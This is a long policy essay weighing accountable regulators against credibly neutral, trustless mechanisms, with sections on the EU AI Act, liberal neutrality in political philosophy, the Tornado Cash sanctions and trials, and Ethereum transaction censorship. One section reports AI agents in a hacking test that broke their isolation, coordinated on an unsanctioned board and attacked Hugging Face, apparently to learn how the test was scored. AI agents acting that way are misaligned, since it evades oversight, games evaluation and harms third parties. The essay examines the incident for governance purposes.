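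How much control seems justified depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 8% or 9%. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, called figures around 10% almost the most inconvenient possible. Wiblin said the benefits of speed would clearly outweigh the risk if the chance were one in a thousand, while the present course would be crazy if it were one in two.

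### Authorities that others can correct

Trust minimization is meant to leave nobody with the power to do wrong, whereas accountable officials keep that power under supervision. Others can find out how the officials use it, reverse their decisions and remove them. The advantage of accountability is that an official can respond to a danger nobody foresaw when the rules were written.

It also makes sense to give an official the power to block a model, and to let others review that decision, because a wrongful block is easier to undo than a wrongful release. If an official wrongly blocks a model, its users lose weeks or months of service, and a court can lift the order. If a developer wrongly releases a model that helps people make weapons, no court can take it back. The argument fails if the official can use the power to escape review, which is the danger Davidson and his colleagues describe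 in their study of AI-enabled coups.

The European Union's AI Act combines several checks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and tell the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and the elected European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. By contrast, the US order against Fable 5 gave Anthropic 90 minutes, which left hardly any time for anyone else to review the decision.

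Courts and voters can act only on what they know, so accountability also needs people who can inspect AI companies from the inside. Illinois's AI law uses audits for this purpose. An auditor can examine safety tests that a company would never publish. However, auditors have less reason to be thorough if the company chooses and pays them, and an unfavorable report changes nothing unless a regulator, a court or the public acts on it.

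The chip controls show that such checks are useful but slow. A congressional committee published the licensing figures, a senator challenged the department in writing, and reporters visited the address of an approved buyer. Each revealed something that officials had not volunteered. But Megaspeed was under investigation for about two years before the blacklisting, which is a third of the time left before superintelligence under the short-timelines objection. The people with the most reason to want a strong authority, those who expect superintelligence soon, can therefore least expect its mistakes to come to light in time.

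### Capture, armies and outdated rules

Supporters of d/acc reply first that powerful interests will capture the authority and make it serve them instead of the public. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that putting all the power into one organization would create "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape".

The H200 licenses give some support to this fear. Kessler pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that the owners of one approved buyer, New Matrix, had ties to a private equity firm under US restrictions, and that its office near Beijing was empty when The New York Times visited. The government also takes a share of the revenue from each sale.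 These facts show that a control point built for security can end up serving trade, but they don't prove capture, because the president had decided to allow the sales and Kessler may simply have been carrying out policy.

Buterin's second reply is that governments exempt their own armed forces, and the AI Act does exclude systems used only for military purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues are similarly pessimistic and expect armies to want the abilities that a voluntary pause would forbid, so they rely on the threat that rival states would sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. The military exemption is a serious gap in any plan for regulation, including the liability rules Buterin prefers. Only defenses such as air filters and secure software protect people regardless of who launches an attack.

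His third reply, that rules are written for current technology and soon go out of date, has the most evidence. After the first chip limits, chipmakers designed chips that fell just below them, and the later limits didn't cover rented computing until November 2026. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Yet Buterin notes that newer models such as OpenAI's o1 shift much of the computation from training to use, which a training threshold doesn't measure.

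An authority with discretion can respond to this by revising the numbers. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold, whereas a limit fixed in a protocol or a treaty is much harder to update. But under Buterin's rules for neutral mechanisms, each revision means that trust in the threshold's neutrality has to be built again, because officials and company lobbyists know which companies a new threshold would catch. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer liability to licensing for the safeguards on AI models, since best practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to follow it.

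### The attack on Hugging Face

Both sides cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as evidence. OpenAI's agents attacked the company between 11 and 13 July, during a hacking test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored.

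Supporters of d/acc argue that the harm came from the kind of institution that others want to trust with powerful AI. OpenAI had the most advanced models, a security team and strong reasons to avoid the embarrassment, but it did not recognize its own agents until a week after the attack ended. Licensing might not have helped, since OpenAI would have been among the first to receive a license.

Supporters of control points stress that investigators then had a company to question and records to read. OpenAI moved to contain the agents and later suspended some of its training for two weeks. If an anonymous person had run an open-weight model on rented machines, Hugging Face might never have learned who attacked it, and nobody could have switched off the other copies.

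Supporters of control points are right that having a known developer helped, but OpenAI decided on the pause itself. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry only in September, Axios reported, after OpenAI had restarted its largest training run. The case shows that a central developer can investigate and stop, but not that anyone could have forced it to. It is a good argument for letting outside inspectors examine and halt tests inside AI companies, which many people on both sides could accept.

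## The objection from political philosophy that no rule is neutral

Buterin's preference for rules over officials assumes that a rule can be neutral. Political philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a state can be neutral and whether it should be. They mostly mean neutrality between conceptions of the good, which are people's ideas of what makes a life worth living. A devout Catholic, a painter and someone who lives for softball have different conceptions of the good, and a law can make life easier for one than for another.

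### Why liberals wanted a neutral state

*Liberal neutrality on the good* says that supporters of state neutrality see it as religious tolerance extended to every disagreement about how to live. John Rawls gave the best-known argument for it. In *Public Reason Revisited*, he observes that free institutions normally lead people to conflicting religious, philosophical and moral doctrines, so a free society cannot expect the disagreement to end.

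Rawls (2001) also points out in *Justice as Fairness* that people are born into a political society and cannot leave it as they could leave a club or a church. The state backs its laws with force, and in a democracy all citizens share that power equally. Rawls argues that if most citizens believe nobody outside their church can be saved, it is unreasonable for them to use this power to impose the belief on others, who have an equal share in it. His argument doesn't require showing that the belief is false.

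According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), Charles Larmore holds that respecting people as reasoning beings means being able to justify coercive principles to them as well as to ourselves. Citizens who disagree about the good life therefore have to argue from common ground. For example, a Catholic and an atheist can both accept reasons for a law against theft, but not for a law that makes everyone attend Mass.

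### Aim, justification, effect and treatment

Whether a policy counts as neutral depends on which part of it one examines. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, separates the intentions behind a policy, the policy itself and its effects. This gives four kinds of neutrality:

- Neutrality of aim: the state does not try to make any conception of the good more or less successful.
- Neutrality of justification: the state's reasons do not include a judgment that one conception is better than another. Larmore's version is of this kind.
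- Neutrality of effect: compared with some baseline, the policy does not make one conception more successful than its rivals.
- Neutrality of treatment: the state helps or hinders rival conceptions equally, however well each of them then does.

A policy can fail to be neutral even when the intentions behind it are neutral. Suppose a government makes the majority's religion official because this will make people more willing to obey the law. Patten counts the government's intentions as neutral because it takes no view on whether the religion is true, but members of other religions would be unlikely to call the policy neutral. One possible fix, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to forbid the state to promote one conception of the good even as a means to a neutral end.

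Neutrality of effect has the opposite problem, because almost no policy achieves it. Freedom of religion, for example, makes it harder for an unappealing church to keep its members because it lets them leave. Kymlicka (1989) made this kind of point in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* while defending liberals against the charge that their state favors individualistic ways of life. Rawls claimed neutrality of aim for his own theory, but not neutrality of effect.

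Patten prefers neutrality of treatment. He imagines a town that opens a public field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball, but so few want cricket that they never have enough players for a game. The town has still treated both groups equally, because they have the same right to the field. A government that taxed the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival way of life at 25% would be treating them unequally, even if the difference changed nobody's behavior and officials had no preference between the two.

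The reason for this is a concern for fairness. If a town taxes everyone to build an expensive lacrosse stadium and builds nothing comparable for anyone else, lacrosse fans are using the state to make others pay for their hobby. The others lose part of their fair opportunity to live by their own values. Patten treats this as a strong reason against such policies, though other reasons can sometimes outweigh it.

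### Raz and the problem of the baseline

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that political neutrality cannot be achieved or even approximated. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) recounts Raz's example of Uruguay, which had no relations with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose Uruguay could export something that is useful to both armies but that only one is short of. Starting to export it would help that army in the war, while staying out would leave that army worse off than it could have been. Whether Uruguay is neutral depends on whether the baseline is what it did before the war or what it could do now. Raz claims that there are always conflicting baselines and no rational grounds for preferring one.

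Wojciech Sadurski replied that the two sides' rational expectations are the baseline. Both went to war with some idea of who would supply them, so Uruguay hinders neither side by continuing not to trade. Iwasa objects that rational people can expect different things in the same circumstances. Sadurski's answer is convincing where habits are settled, as in Uruguay's case, but it helps little with a new institution, because nobody has formed expectations about it yet.

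Iwasa adds an arithmetic argument. Suppose the state supplies a single good, and two people want it at levels −4 and 6. A supply of 1 is neutral because it is five units from what each wants. If a third person wants exactly 1, that supply favors her, and no other level is equally far from all three. With millions of people, a neutral level almost certainly does not exist. The arithmetic is correct, but it measures how satisfied people end up, so it counts only against neutrality of effect. If the three each had one vote on the level, they would probably settle on 1. The third person would get exactly what she wanted, but the voting rule would not have favored her.

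### The perfectionists' objection

Raz also thought neutrality was undesirable, as *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* (1991) explains. He was a perfectionist, meaning he believed that some ways of living are objectively better than others and that the state may promote them. He thought people need worthwhile options to direct their own lives, and he feared that strict neutrality would endanger many cherished parts of culture. George Sher, in *Beyond Neutrality* (1997), argued that governments may try to promote the good just as private individuals may. On this view, someone drawn into a better life by a subsidy has little to complain about, because they have gained from it.

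Patten replies that such policies never persuade everyone. Suppose a city subsidizes opera, and 200 of its 300 fans of musicals come to prefer opera. The remaining 100 pay taxes for something they don't want, and musicals may become worse or more expensive because most of the audience has left. Patten accepts that a small subsidy could still be right if opera would otherwise vanish. Mang, in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, defends such moderate measures more strongly, arguing that they promote citizens' welfare without showing disrespect and are not necessarily unfair to anyone. The two positions are close in practice, since Patten permits some subsidies and Mang defends only moderate ones.

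Perfectionists also dispute Larmore's argument from respect. A government that openly explains why it favors a way of life appeals to citizens' reason, which is arguably a way of respecting them. Defenders of neutrality answer that some beliefs are so central to people's identity that a government makes those people lesser citizens when it disparages the beliefs. This answer is strong for religion but weak for musicals, because few people build their identity around musicals.

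Iwasa takes a more abstract criticism from Michael Perry, that nobody can justify neutrality neutrally, because a supporter of theocracy would reject the justification. Patten concedes the point. He derives neutrality from a liberal value, people's fair opportunity to determine their own lives, and says that the state owes no neutrality to conceptions of the good that would deny others this opportunity.

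### Equal rules and unequal holdings

Raz used an example from Alan Montefiore to show that acting neutrally can be unfair. Two children ask their father to take sides in a quarrel. If he stays out, or helps both equally, the older and stronger child will win. The same objection can be made to property law. If one family owns $1 million and another $1,000, a law that protects both families' property equally also protects the gap between them.

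Liberals reply that a fair distribution has to come first. Patten builds on a passage in which Rawls argues that the state should not make some citizens pay for benefits that only others want. Rawls assumes there that the state has already secured a just distribution of income and wealth. His argument therefore does not protect the richer family from taxes that correct an unjust distribution.

However, neutrality cannot settle which distribution is just. *Political Liberalism*, a review essay on Rawls's book of the same name, notes that libertarians who defend the market economy and egalitarians who defend the welfare state both want a neutral government. Even after a fair start, some ways of life will do worse than others. Patten thinks people should take responsibility for their unusual or expensive tastes, so the cricketers have no claim to extra help. He admits that this depends on the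 disputed view that justice requires fair shares of resources, not equal success.

DeVries (2020) argues that states cannot avoid giving some ways of life advantages over others, and that attempts to even these out, whether in resources or in well-being, fail to respect citizens as moral equals. DeVries considers neutrality appropriate only under more limited conditions, in the form of a lottery.

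### What kind of neutrality Buterin wants

Liberals want neutrality between ways of life, whereas Buterin wants mechanisms that do not discriminate for or against specific people. His four rules tell designers not to name specific people and to keep the design open, simple and stable. Together, the rules come close to neutrality of aim with publicity added. The main difference is that outsiders judge the design rather than the designer's motives, which they cannot see, so a selfish designer can still design a mechanism that passes.

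Credible neutrality does not guarantee particular effects or equal treatment of ways of life. Suppose a town puts a special tax on lacrosse tickets purely to raise money. The tax does not name specific people or set a target for how much lacrosse people play, and it is simple enough for anyone to check, so it would probably satisfy Buterin's rules. Patten considers such a tax unfair because it burdens one activity, even though anyone can avoid it by giving up lacrosse.

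Buterin's "veil of ignorance" also hides less than the one he borrowed from Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines people who do not know their class, abilities or conception of the good, so they have to allow for being among the worst off. Buterin's designers only cannot foresee which individuals will profit years later, so a rich designer can still be fairly confident that a rule favoring the rich will benefit her.

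His own examples all treat something equally, and all of them leave some people better placed than others:

| Rule | What it treats equally | Who still does better |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed reward for each mined block | Blocks | Miners with cheap electricity |
| Private property | Each owner's right to keep or trade what is theirs | Those who start with more |
| A 20-year monopoly for any invention | Inventions that qualify | Inventors whose work can be sold |
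| Hiding any post that five users flag | Flags | Groups with many members |

If a block's reward is worth $300, a miner who spends $100 on electricity to produce it keeps $200, while one who spends $280 keeps $20. The rule pays miners equally per block, but not per dollar spent or per hour worked. Buterin could reply that the network is buying blocks, not effort. That is a good reason for the rule, but it doesn't follow from neutrality.

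Buterin partly agrees with the philosophers' criticism on property. He thinks it is a mistake to regard carbon taxes as state intervention while treating the enforcement of property rights as mere natural law. He values property because it is a neutral mechanism that solves many problems. But even rules for trading land that treat everyone alike start from existing ownership, which depends on who conquered, inherited or bought the land.

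Buterin contrasts patents with a committee that distributes $1 billion among people trying to cure cancer. The committee openly favors one disease, but patents are also biased, toward whatever a firm can sell under a monopoly. A company can profit from a new cancer drug, for example, but hardly from discovering that a daily walk prevents cancer. Somebody also has to decide what counts as an invention, which Buterin acknowledges is difficult in borderline cases.

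The rule about flagged posts resembles the town's sports field. A group of 5,000 can hide everything a group of four writes, but the four can never hide a post without outside help. More is at stake than in cricket, because the smaller group may be unable to speak about its religion or morals, and Patten considers neutrality especially important for such commitments. Buterin defends the rule on the grounds that a diverse public can agree on it, but this may not reassure the four.

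### What "credible" adds

Buterin requires fairness that even an uneducated observer can see. Rawls also wanted fairness to be public, but he required a public basis of justification, meaning reasons that citizens with different doctrines could accept. A miner with expensive electricity may be able to confirm that every block earns the same reward, but Rawls's standard would still require a reason he could accept for paying miners by the block.

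Buterin and Rawls also want agreement for different reasons. Buterin's reason is largely practical, since he wants participants to stay. Rawls cared about why a system was stable, not only whether it was. He wanted people who grew up under just institutions to support them from a sense of justice, and he rejected political principles that were merely a workable compromise between existing interests. The designers of a payment network can reasonably aim lower, because people can decline to use it, which they can't do with their country's laws.

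Buterin's standard is more demanding in another respect. Citizens may accept the reasons for a fair distribution of wealth but argue for decades over whether their country has achieved it. A mechanism that leaves so much room for doubt is not credibly neutral by his standard, though he would accept an imperfectly neutral one in the short term if nothing better existed.

This demand for visible fairness has a drawback, because it pushes designers toward things they can count. Suppose a town gives sports clubs $100 per member. A softball club with 300 members gets $30,000, and a cricket club with 20 gets $2,000. Everyone can check the sums, but the cricket club can't afford a pitch. The town could instead give each club a usable ground, but then officials would have to judge whether a cricket pitch and a softball diamond are comparable, and residents could accuse them of favoritism.

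Patten calls this second approach evenhandedness and treats it as one of three ways for a state to be neutral. The others are to leave people's choices alone, as in a free market, and to provide things that nearly everyone needs, such as a fire service. Credible neutrality fits those two much better because they require fewer judgments about what counts as equivalent. It fits poorly with the rights of religious and cultural minorities, which Patten links to evenhandedness. Minorities often need something different from the majority, and no simple count shows how much of it would count as equal treatment.

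### More neutral by which baseline?

Buterin claims only that some mechanisms are much more neutral than others. Raz's argument about baselines does not refute this, because some mechanisms rank the same way on every plausible baseline. Suppose ten people, including Bob, are to share 100 coins. Giving Bob all the coins is less neutral than either paying one coin for each of 100 mined blocks or giving everyone ten coins. This is true whether the baseline is equal pay per block or equal shares per person, unless Bob mined every block.

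Whether paying per block is more neutral than paying per person depends on what one chooses to count. Equal shares favor people who did nothing if the baseline is blocks, while payment per block favors people with mining machines if the baseline is people. A blockchain has a good practical reason to count blocks, since one person can pose as many people but cannot fake a mined block. But that reason concerns what a network can verify, and someone without a mining machine can accept it and still deny that the rule is neutral toward her.

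## Whether neutrality survives legal pressure: Tornado Cash and transaction censorship

A rule can treat everyone alike only as long as people carry it out, and governments can punish those people. Ethereum's validity check doesn't depend on who is paying, but courts can fine or imprison the people who write the software, assemble the blocks and vote on them. The closest thing to a test so far of whether neutrality survives this pressure is Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum that hides where money came from. The United States kept it under sanctions from August 2022 to March 2025, and prosecutors in two countries charged its developers with crimes.

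### A service nobody could switch off

Payments on Ethereum are public, so anyone who connects an address to a person can look up what that person has paid and received. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that breaks the link between sender and recipient by pooling many people's money. Judge Willett (2024) explains how it works in *Van Loon v. TREA*, a ruling of the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit.

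Suppose Alice wants to move 100 ether without showing where it came from. She sends it to a smart contract, called a pool, that takes deposits of exactly 100 ether, and she receives a secret password. Later, the contract checks the password and pays 100 ether to her second address. If Alice is the pool's only user, anyone can see that both addresses are hers. If five people have made deposits, an observer who knows nothing else has a one in five chance of guessing which deposit was hers, and with thousands of users the two addresses are very hard to link.

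Alice's second address needs ether to pay the network's fee, but sending it from her first address would link the two. Intermediaries offer to pay the fee and deduct it, plus a commission, from her withdrawal. They never hold her money, and she can withdraw without using them.

Developers including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov uploaded the first Tornado Cash contracts in 2019. They could change the pools until 2020, when they gave up that control in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. The ceremony made at least twenty contracts, including the pools, permanent. Holders of the TORN token can vote on some optional features, but no vote can alter or remove a pool.

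The pools do well by Buterin's four rules. Their code singles out nobody, is public and cannot be changed, although few users could check the cryptography themselves. They therefore served the Lazarus Group, which steals cryptocurrency for North Korea, on the same terms as Tyler Almeida, who wanted to donate to Ukraine without Russian hackers tracing the gift to him.

### Sanctions, a ruling and a delisting

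On 8 August 2022, the U.S. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list. According to *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), criminals had used the service to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group. A Dutch court that examined nearly the same period identified only $2.2 billion in criminal ether, though it did not rule out further laundering.

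Before Tornado Cash, OFAC had never sanctioned a software protocol that was not an entity, according to Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022). OFAC listed the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address, barring Americans from dealing with any of them. The Treasury said Tornado Cash had repeatedly failed to impose effective controls against money laundering. That criticism makes sense for the website, which its operators could change, but nobody could have added controls to the pools.

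Six users, including Almeida, sued the Treasury, lost in a Texas district court and won on appeal on 26 November 2024. The law behind the sanctions lets the president block property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest. As Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) summarizes the ruling, the permanent contracts were not property because nobody owned them, controlled them or could keep others from using them. The district court had compared the contracts to vending machines, but the appeals judges objected that a vending machine has an owner.

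The ruling interprets one statute and gives mixers no general right to operate. It also does not protect the contracts that people could still change. Willett called the government's worries about money laundering "undeniably legitimate" and suggested that Congress might update the law, which dates from the Carter administration.

The Treasury did not appeal. On 21 March 2025 it took Tornado Cash off the list, citing the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. The delisting went further than the court had required because it covered the website as well as the contracts. Semenov stayed on the list, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

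The same day, the U.S. Department of Justice told the district court that the case was moot (*Notice*, 2025). The users objected within days that OFAC could not escape a judgment this way, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*. They had a practical reason to want a judgment, since an agency can reverse its own delisting more easily than it can defy a court.

### The developers on trial

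Dutch authorities arrested Pertsev in August 2022. In May 2024 a court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. According to *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, published by the Dutch judiciary (Rechtspraak), Pertsev said the technology made it impossible for him to prevent abuse. The court answered that he and his co-founders had designed it that way, and that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, "he should have built it in".

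Immutability thus protected the pools from the sanctions in the United States, because nobody controlled them, but in the Netherlands it counted against one of the people who had given up control.

Pertsev's appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, compares the verdict to prosecuting a carmaker because robbers escaped in one of its cars. According to the DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, she also asks whether someone who cannot change code should be responsible forever for what others do with it. The comparison leaves out much of what the court relied on. Pertsev belonged to chat groups that discussed the thefts and the stolen money arriving in Tornado Cash, and he kept improving the service until his arrest. De Boer's question is harder to answer, because the pools would have kept working even if he had quit.

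The Tornado Cash website may be Pertsev's weak point on appeal, because the developers could change it. According to one spectator's account of a preliminary hearing, relayed by L33tz in *Pertsev Appeal*, the prosecution says that most transactions went through the website. The defense objects that the evidence for this is 123 records from one intermediary over one week. Even if the prosecution is right, the developers could only have made laundering less convenient, because a thief can bypass the website. Pertsev left pretrial detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. By mid-2026 the court had not announced a date, and a moderator at a Dutch industry event hoped for 2027.

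US authorities arrested Storm in August 2023. Two years later a jury convicted him of running an unlicensed money transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. He has not been sentenced, and the DeFi Education Fund puts the maximum at five years. He has asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him despite the verdict. She had not ruled on that request when she moved his retrial on the other two charges to 26 April 2027 in August 2026, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

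At a hearing in April 2026, Failla asked whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime. The prosecutor said no, but suggested that maintaining it could be, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. His office argues that Storm updated the service and collected millions in fees knowing that sanctioned hackers were using it. After the verdict, a senior Justice Department official had said that writing code without malicious intent is not a crime, and that the department would not bring new cases over truly decentralized protocols. The New York prosecutors have continued the case against Storm, and 66 organizations have asked the administration to drop it.

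If maintaining a protocol can be a crime, Ethereum is more exposed than the pools were, because several teams continually update its client software, while the pools need no maintenance. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would also protect Ethereum less. The court ruled against the sanctions on the pools because nobody could change them, but the people who develop and run Ethereum can change it, and did so in 2016 to undo the theft from The DAO.

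### How filtering entered the blocks

The sanctions also created legal risk for people who had never worked on Tornado Cash. A builder in the United States who included a Tornado Cash withdrawal in a block might have been taking part in a prohibited transaction. The Treasury's announcement did not mention builders or validators, so they had to guess at the risk.

Much of the filtering took place at the relays, which pass builders' blocks to proposers. Some relay operators announced that they would comply with the sanctions list. A proposer who wanted to obey the law could then connect only to those relays, without having to inspect transactions. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) concludes that this gave at least some relay operators an incentive to comply.

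The study found that every relay had passed on blocks with forbidden transactions, although relays that promised compliance did so much less often. Most of their lapses came when the sanctions list changed. For example, OFAC added new Ethereum addresses on 8 November 2022, and Flashbots, which ran one of the relays, updated its blacklist two days later. *SoK* (2022), a survey of ways to limit the profits that come from ordering transactions, found that until 8 November only Flashbots had fully kept its promise, while three other relays that claimed to comply had not. Unlike a bank, which may be able to reverse a payment after missing a new name on the list, a relay cannot remove a transaction from the blockchain.

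Relays that made no such promise carried the transactions that others refused. *SoK* therefore concludes that the sanctions delayed these transactions but did not exclude them. The delay was a liveness failure, and its length depended on how many blocks were open to the sender.

Since then, builders have become the more likely place for a filter. In 2024 and 2025, two builders produced over 80% of the blocks, according to *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026), and almost every proposer depended on them. A government that wanted to slow a class of payments would need to pressure only two firms, though that does not mean that either one filters.

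### A minute's delay or a permanent ban

If a share c of blocks excludes a transaction, and each block is an independent draw, the transaction has a 1 − c chance of getting in at each slot. The sender waits 1/(1 − c) slots on average, and each slot lasts 12 seconds. When c is 79%, the average wait is 1/0.21, or about 4.8 slots. Some senders wait longer, so the table also gives the time within which 95% of such transactions would get in.

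| Share of blocks that exclude the transaction | Average wait | 95% get in within |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 seconds | 1 minute |
| 79% | 57 seconds | 2.6 minutes |
| 90% | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| 99.9% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 10 hours |

Filtering does little to stop a payment if even a small share of blocks remains open to it. If the two leading builders refused a payment and together made 80% of blocks, the sender would wait a minute on average. That delay hardly matters to Alice, who may leave her ether in the pool for weeks to hide among other users, but it could ruin a trade if the price moves in the meantime. The waits would be longer than the table shows if a filtering builder tended to win many slots in a row.

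All of this assumes validators accept every valid block. They could instead vote against any block that contains a forbidden transaction, and against any block built on top of it. If validators with more than half of the stake did so, their version of the chain would win, and it would exclude the block of any proposer who included the transaction. The transaction would then have to wait for as long as the majority kept censoring it.

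A filter that covers 99% of blocks delays the sender by 20 minutes, while a boycott by 51% of the stake shuts the sender out. The relay studies indicate that no such boycott was in force in 2022, since sanctioned transactions kept entering the chain. The protocol could not punish a boycott automatically, so the minority would have to respond through the social layer.

The legal argument for filtering may also support a boycott. If adding a sanctioned party's payment to a block counts as dealing with that party, a prosecutor could argue that voting for the block does too. Validators who accept that argument would have to boycott blocks containing such payments or stop validating.

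### Inclusion lists

The Ethereum Foundation's mandate puts censorship resistance first among the properties it requires of Ethereum. Developers have designed a remedy for filtering by builders, called fork-choice enforced inclusion lists (Ethereum Improvement Proposal 7805, or EIP-7805). The fork choice is the rule the software uses to pick between competing versions of the chain.

In each slot, the protocol would draw a small committee of validators at random. Each member publishes a list of valid pending transactions. The builder must include every listed transaction that is still valid and fits in the block. The other validators also collect the lists, and they vote only for a block that meets this requirement. A block without votes is dropped from the chain, so a builder who filters out listed transactions earns nothing from that block.

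Listing is a 1-of-N system because one honest committee member is enough to get a transaction onto a list. Suppose the committee has 16 members and 99% of all validators refuse to list a certain payment. The chance that all 16 members refuse is 0.99^16, or about 85%. In the other 15% of slots, at least one member lists the payment and the builder must include it. The average wait would be under seven slots, or about 80 seconds. Without lists, it would be 20 minutes if 99% of blocks excluded the payment.

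However, enforcing inclusion lists takes more than one honest validator. The 99% in this example refuse to list the payment themselves but still vote against blocks that ignore someone else's list. This is plausible because a cautious firm might avoid naming a sanctioned payment but otherwise run the standard software. If validators with a majority of the stake also refused to enforce the lists, the lists would have no effect. Inclusion lists therefore move the decision from a few builders to the validators who hold most of the stake.

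Inclusion lists would also make neutrality legally riskier for validators. A committee member who lists a withdrawal from a sanctioned service signs a public record of doing so. A validator could leave the withdrawal off its own list, but when its turn came to propose a block, it could no longer comply with sanctions by choosing a relay that filters transactions. It would have to include what others had listed or lose the block. It could argue that the protocol left it no choice, but a court might answer that nobody had to run the software, much as the Dutch judges did in Pertsev's case.

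Self-interest is another difficulty, because validators must list transactions and enforce the lists even when doing so only causes them trouble. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* proposes a variant, Fair Forward Inclusion Lists, and offers a proof that it would invalidate blocks under sustained censorship even if everyone acted only for profit. The paper also warns that limiting what builders can earn from arranging transactions could endanger Ethereum in the long run. None of this was in force in late November 2026, when some developers wanted to drop inclusion lists from the upgrade meant to introduce them.

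### Did the protocol hold, or did the courts rescue it?

Supporters of neutral protocols can claim success. The US government used one of its strongest financial tools against the pools, but they kept accepting deposits and paying out. De Boer says people still use them. Transactions that some relays refused reached the chain through others. The design also helped win the court case, because the judges based their ruling on the fact that the developers had really given up control. If the developers had kept an emergency key, the government could have argued that the pools were the developers' property.

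On the other reading, the pressure eased before it became severe. The United States never told validators to reject blocks, and it lifted the sanctions before inclusion lists or any other remedy existed. Users got relief because of the wording of an old statute and because a new administration chose not to keep fighting. Sanctions can also damage a mixer without stopping it. Its pools hide each user among the others, so if most honest users leave for fear of the law, those who remain get less privacy even though the code works as before.

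The evidence supports the first reading for the contracts and the second for the people around them. No official could switch off a pool, but Pertsev went to prison, Storm may too, and some relays began to filter transactions without a direct order. Ethereum stayed neutral toward Tornado Cash because enough relays, builders and proposers kept carrying its transactions while the risk of punishment was vague. It is uncertain how many would do so under an explicit threat.

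Vlad Zamfir, a researcher who worked on Ethereum's move to proof of stake, thinks the community should not try to keep blockchains outside the law. In a 2019 essay he criticized what he called Szabo's law, the norm that developers should change a protocol only for technical maintenance, never to settle a dispute. He argued that this norm puts blockchains in conflict with legal systems and leaves people with no way to pursue grievances. He wanted blockchain communities to develop their own legal processes for such disputes.

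The Lazarus Group's victims have a grievance of this kind. They can fairly ask why the community rewrote the ledger for people who lost money in The DAO but does nothing for them. Pertsev's conviction also supports part of Zamfir's argument, because building a system that nobody controls did not protect him from the courts. But a process that can take stolen ether from North Korea can also take ether from a judge in The Hague, and a government that wanted this would know whom to pressure. Zamfir's proposal is attractive only if the people running the process could refuse such a demand, and they would face the same threats that relays and validators face now.

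### Cases and measurements still to come

Pertsev's appeal and Storm's retrial should clarify whether people can maintain a neutral tool without risking prison. Acquittals would not change the threat to block production, because neither man is accused of building or voting on blocks.

A law or order that explicitly forbade builders and validators to process certain payments would be a harder test of Ethereum's neutrality. Congress could pass such a law by taking up Willett's suggestion. Researchers could then measure how long the forbidden payments waited and how much of the stake voted against blocks that contained them. If the payments still waited only minutes, Ethereum would have remained neutral under direct pressure. If more than half the stake voted against those blocks, the payments would stop, no matter how many builders were still willing to include them.

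The result would depend heavily on where validators live and who employs them. A single government could not force a boycott if most of the stake were outside its jurisdiction, unless foreign validators complied anyway to protect their business, as the Dutch bank did when it cancelled an ICC judge's card.

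## Whether trustless systems remove trust or move it: thefts from contracts and bridges

Nobody could switch off the Tornado Cash pools or steal the ether in them. Many supporters of trustless systems generalize from such cases that users no longer need to trust anyone once a contract replaces the intermediary. Others argue that trust moves to people whom users notice less. Programmers write the contract and auditors check it. A few people hold the keys to a bridge, and a company runs the website through which its customers sign payments. A lending contract cannot look up prices outside its own blockchain, so it relies on whoever reports them. If any of these people fail, an emergency committee may step in, and users then depend on the committee too.

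Thefts are useful evidence because they reveal whom the users of a system had been relying on.

| System | Advertised protection | What safety depended on | Taken | Who repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract (2016) | Code, with no manager | The programmers | 3.6 million ether, then about $50 million | Ethereum's community, through a fork |
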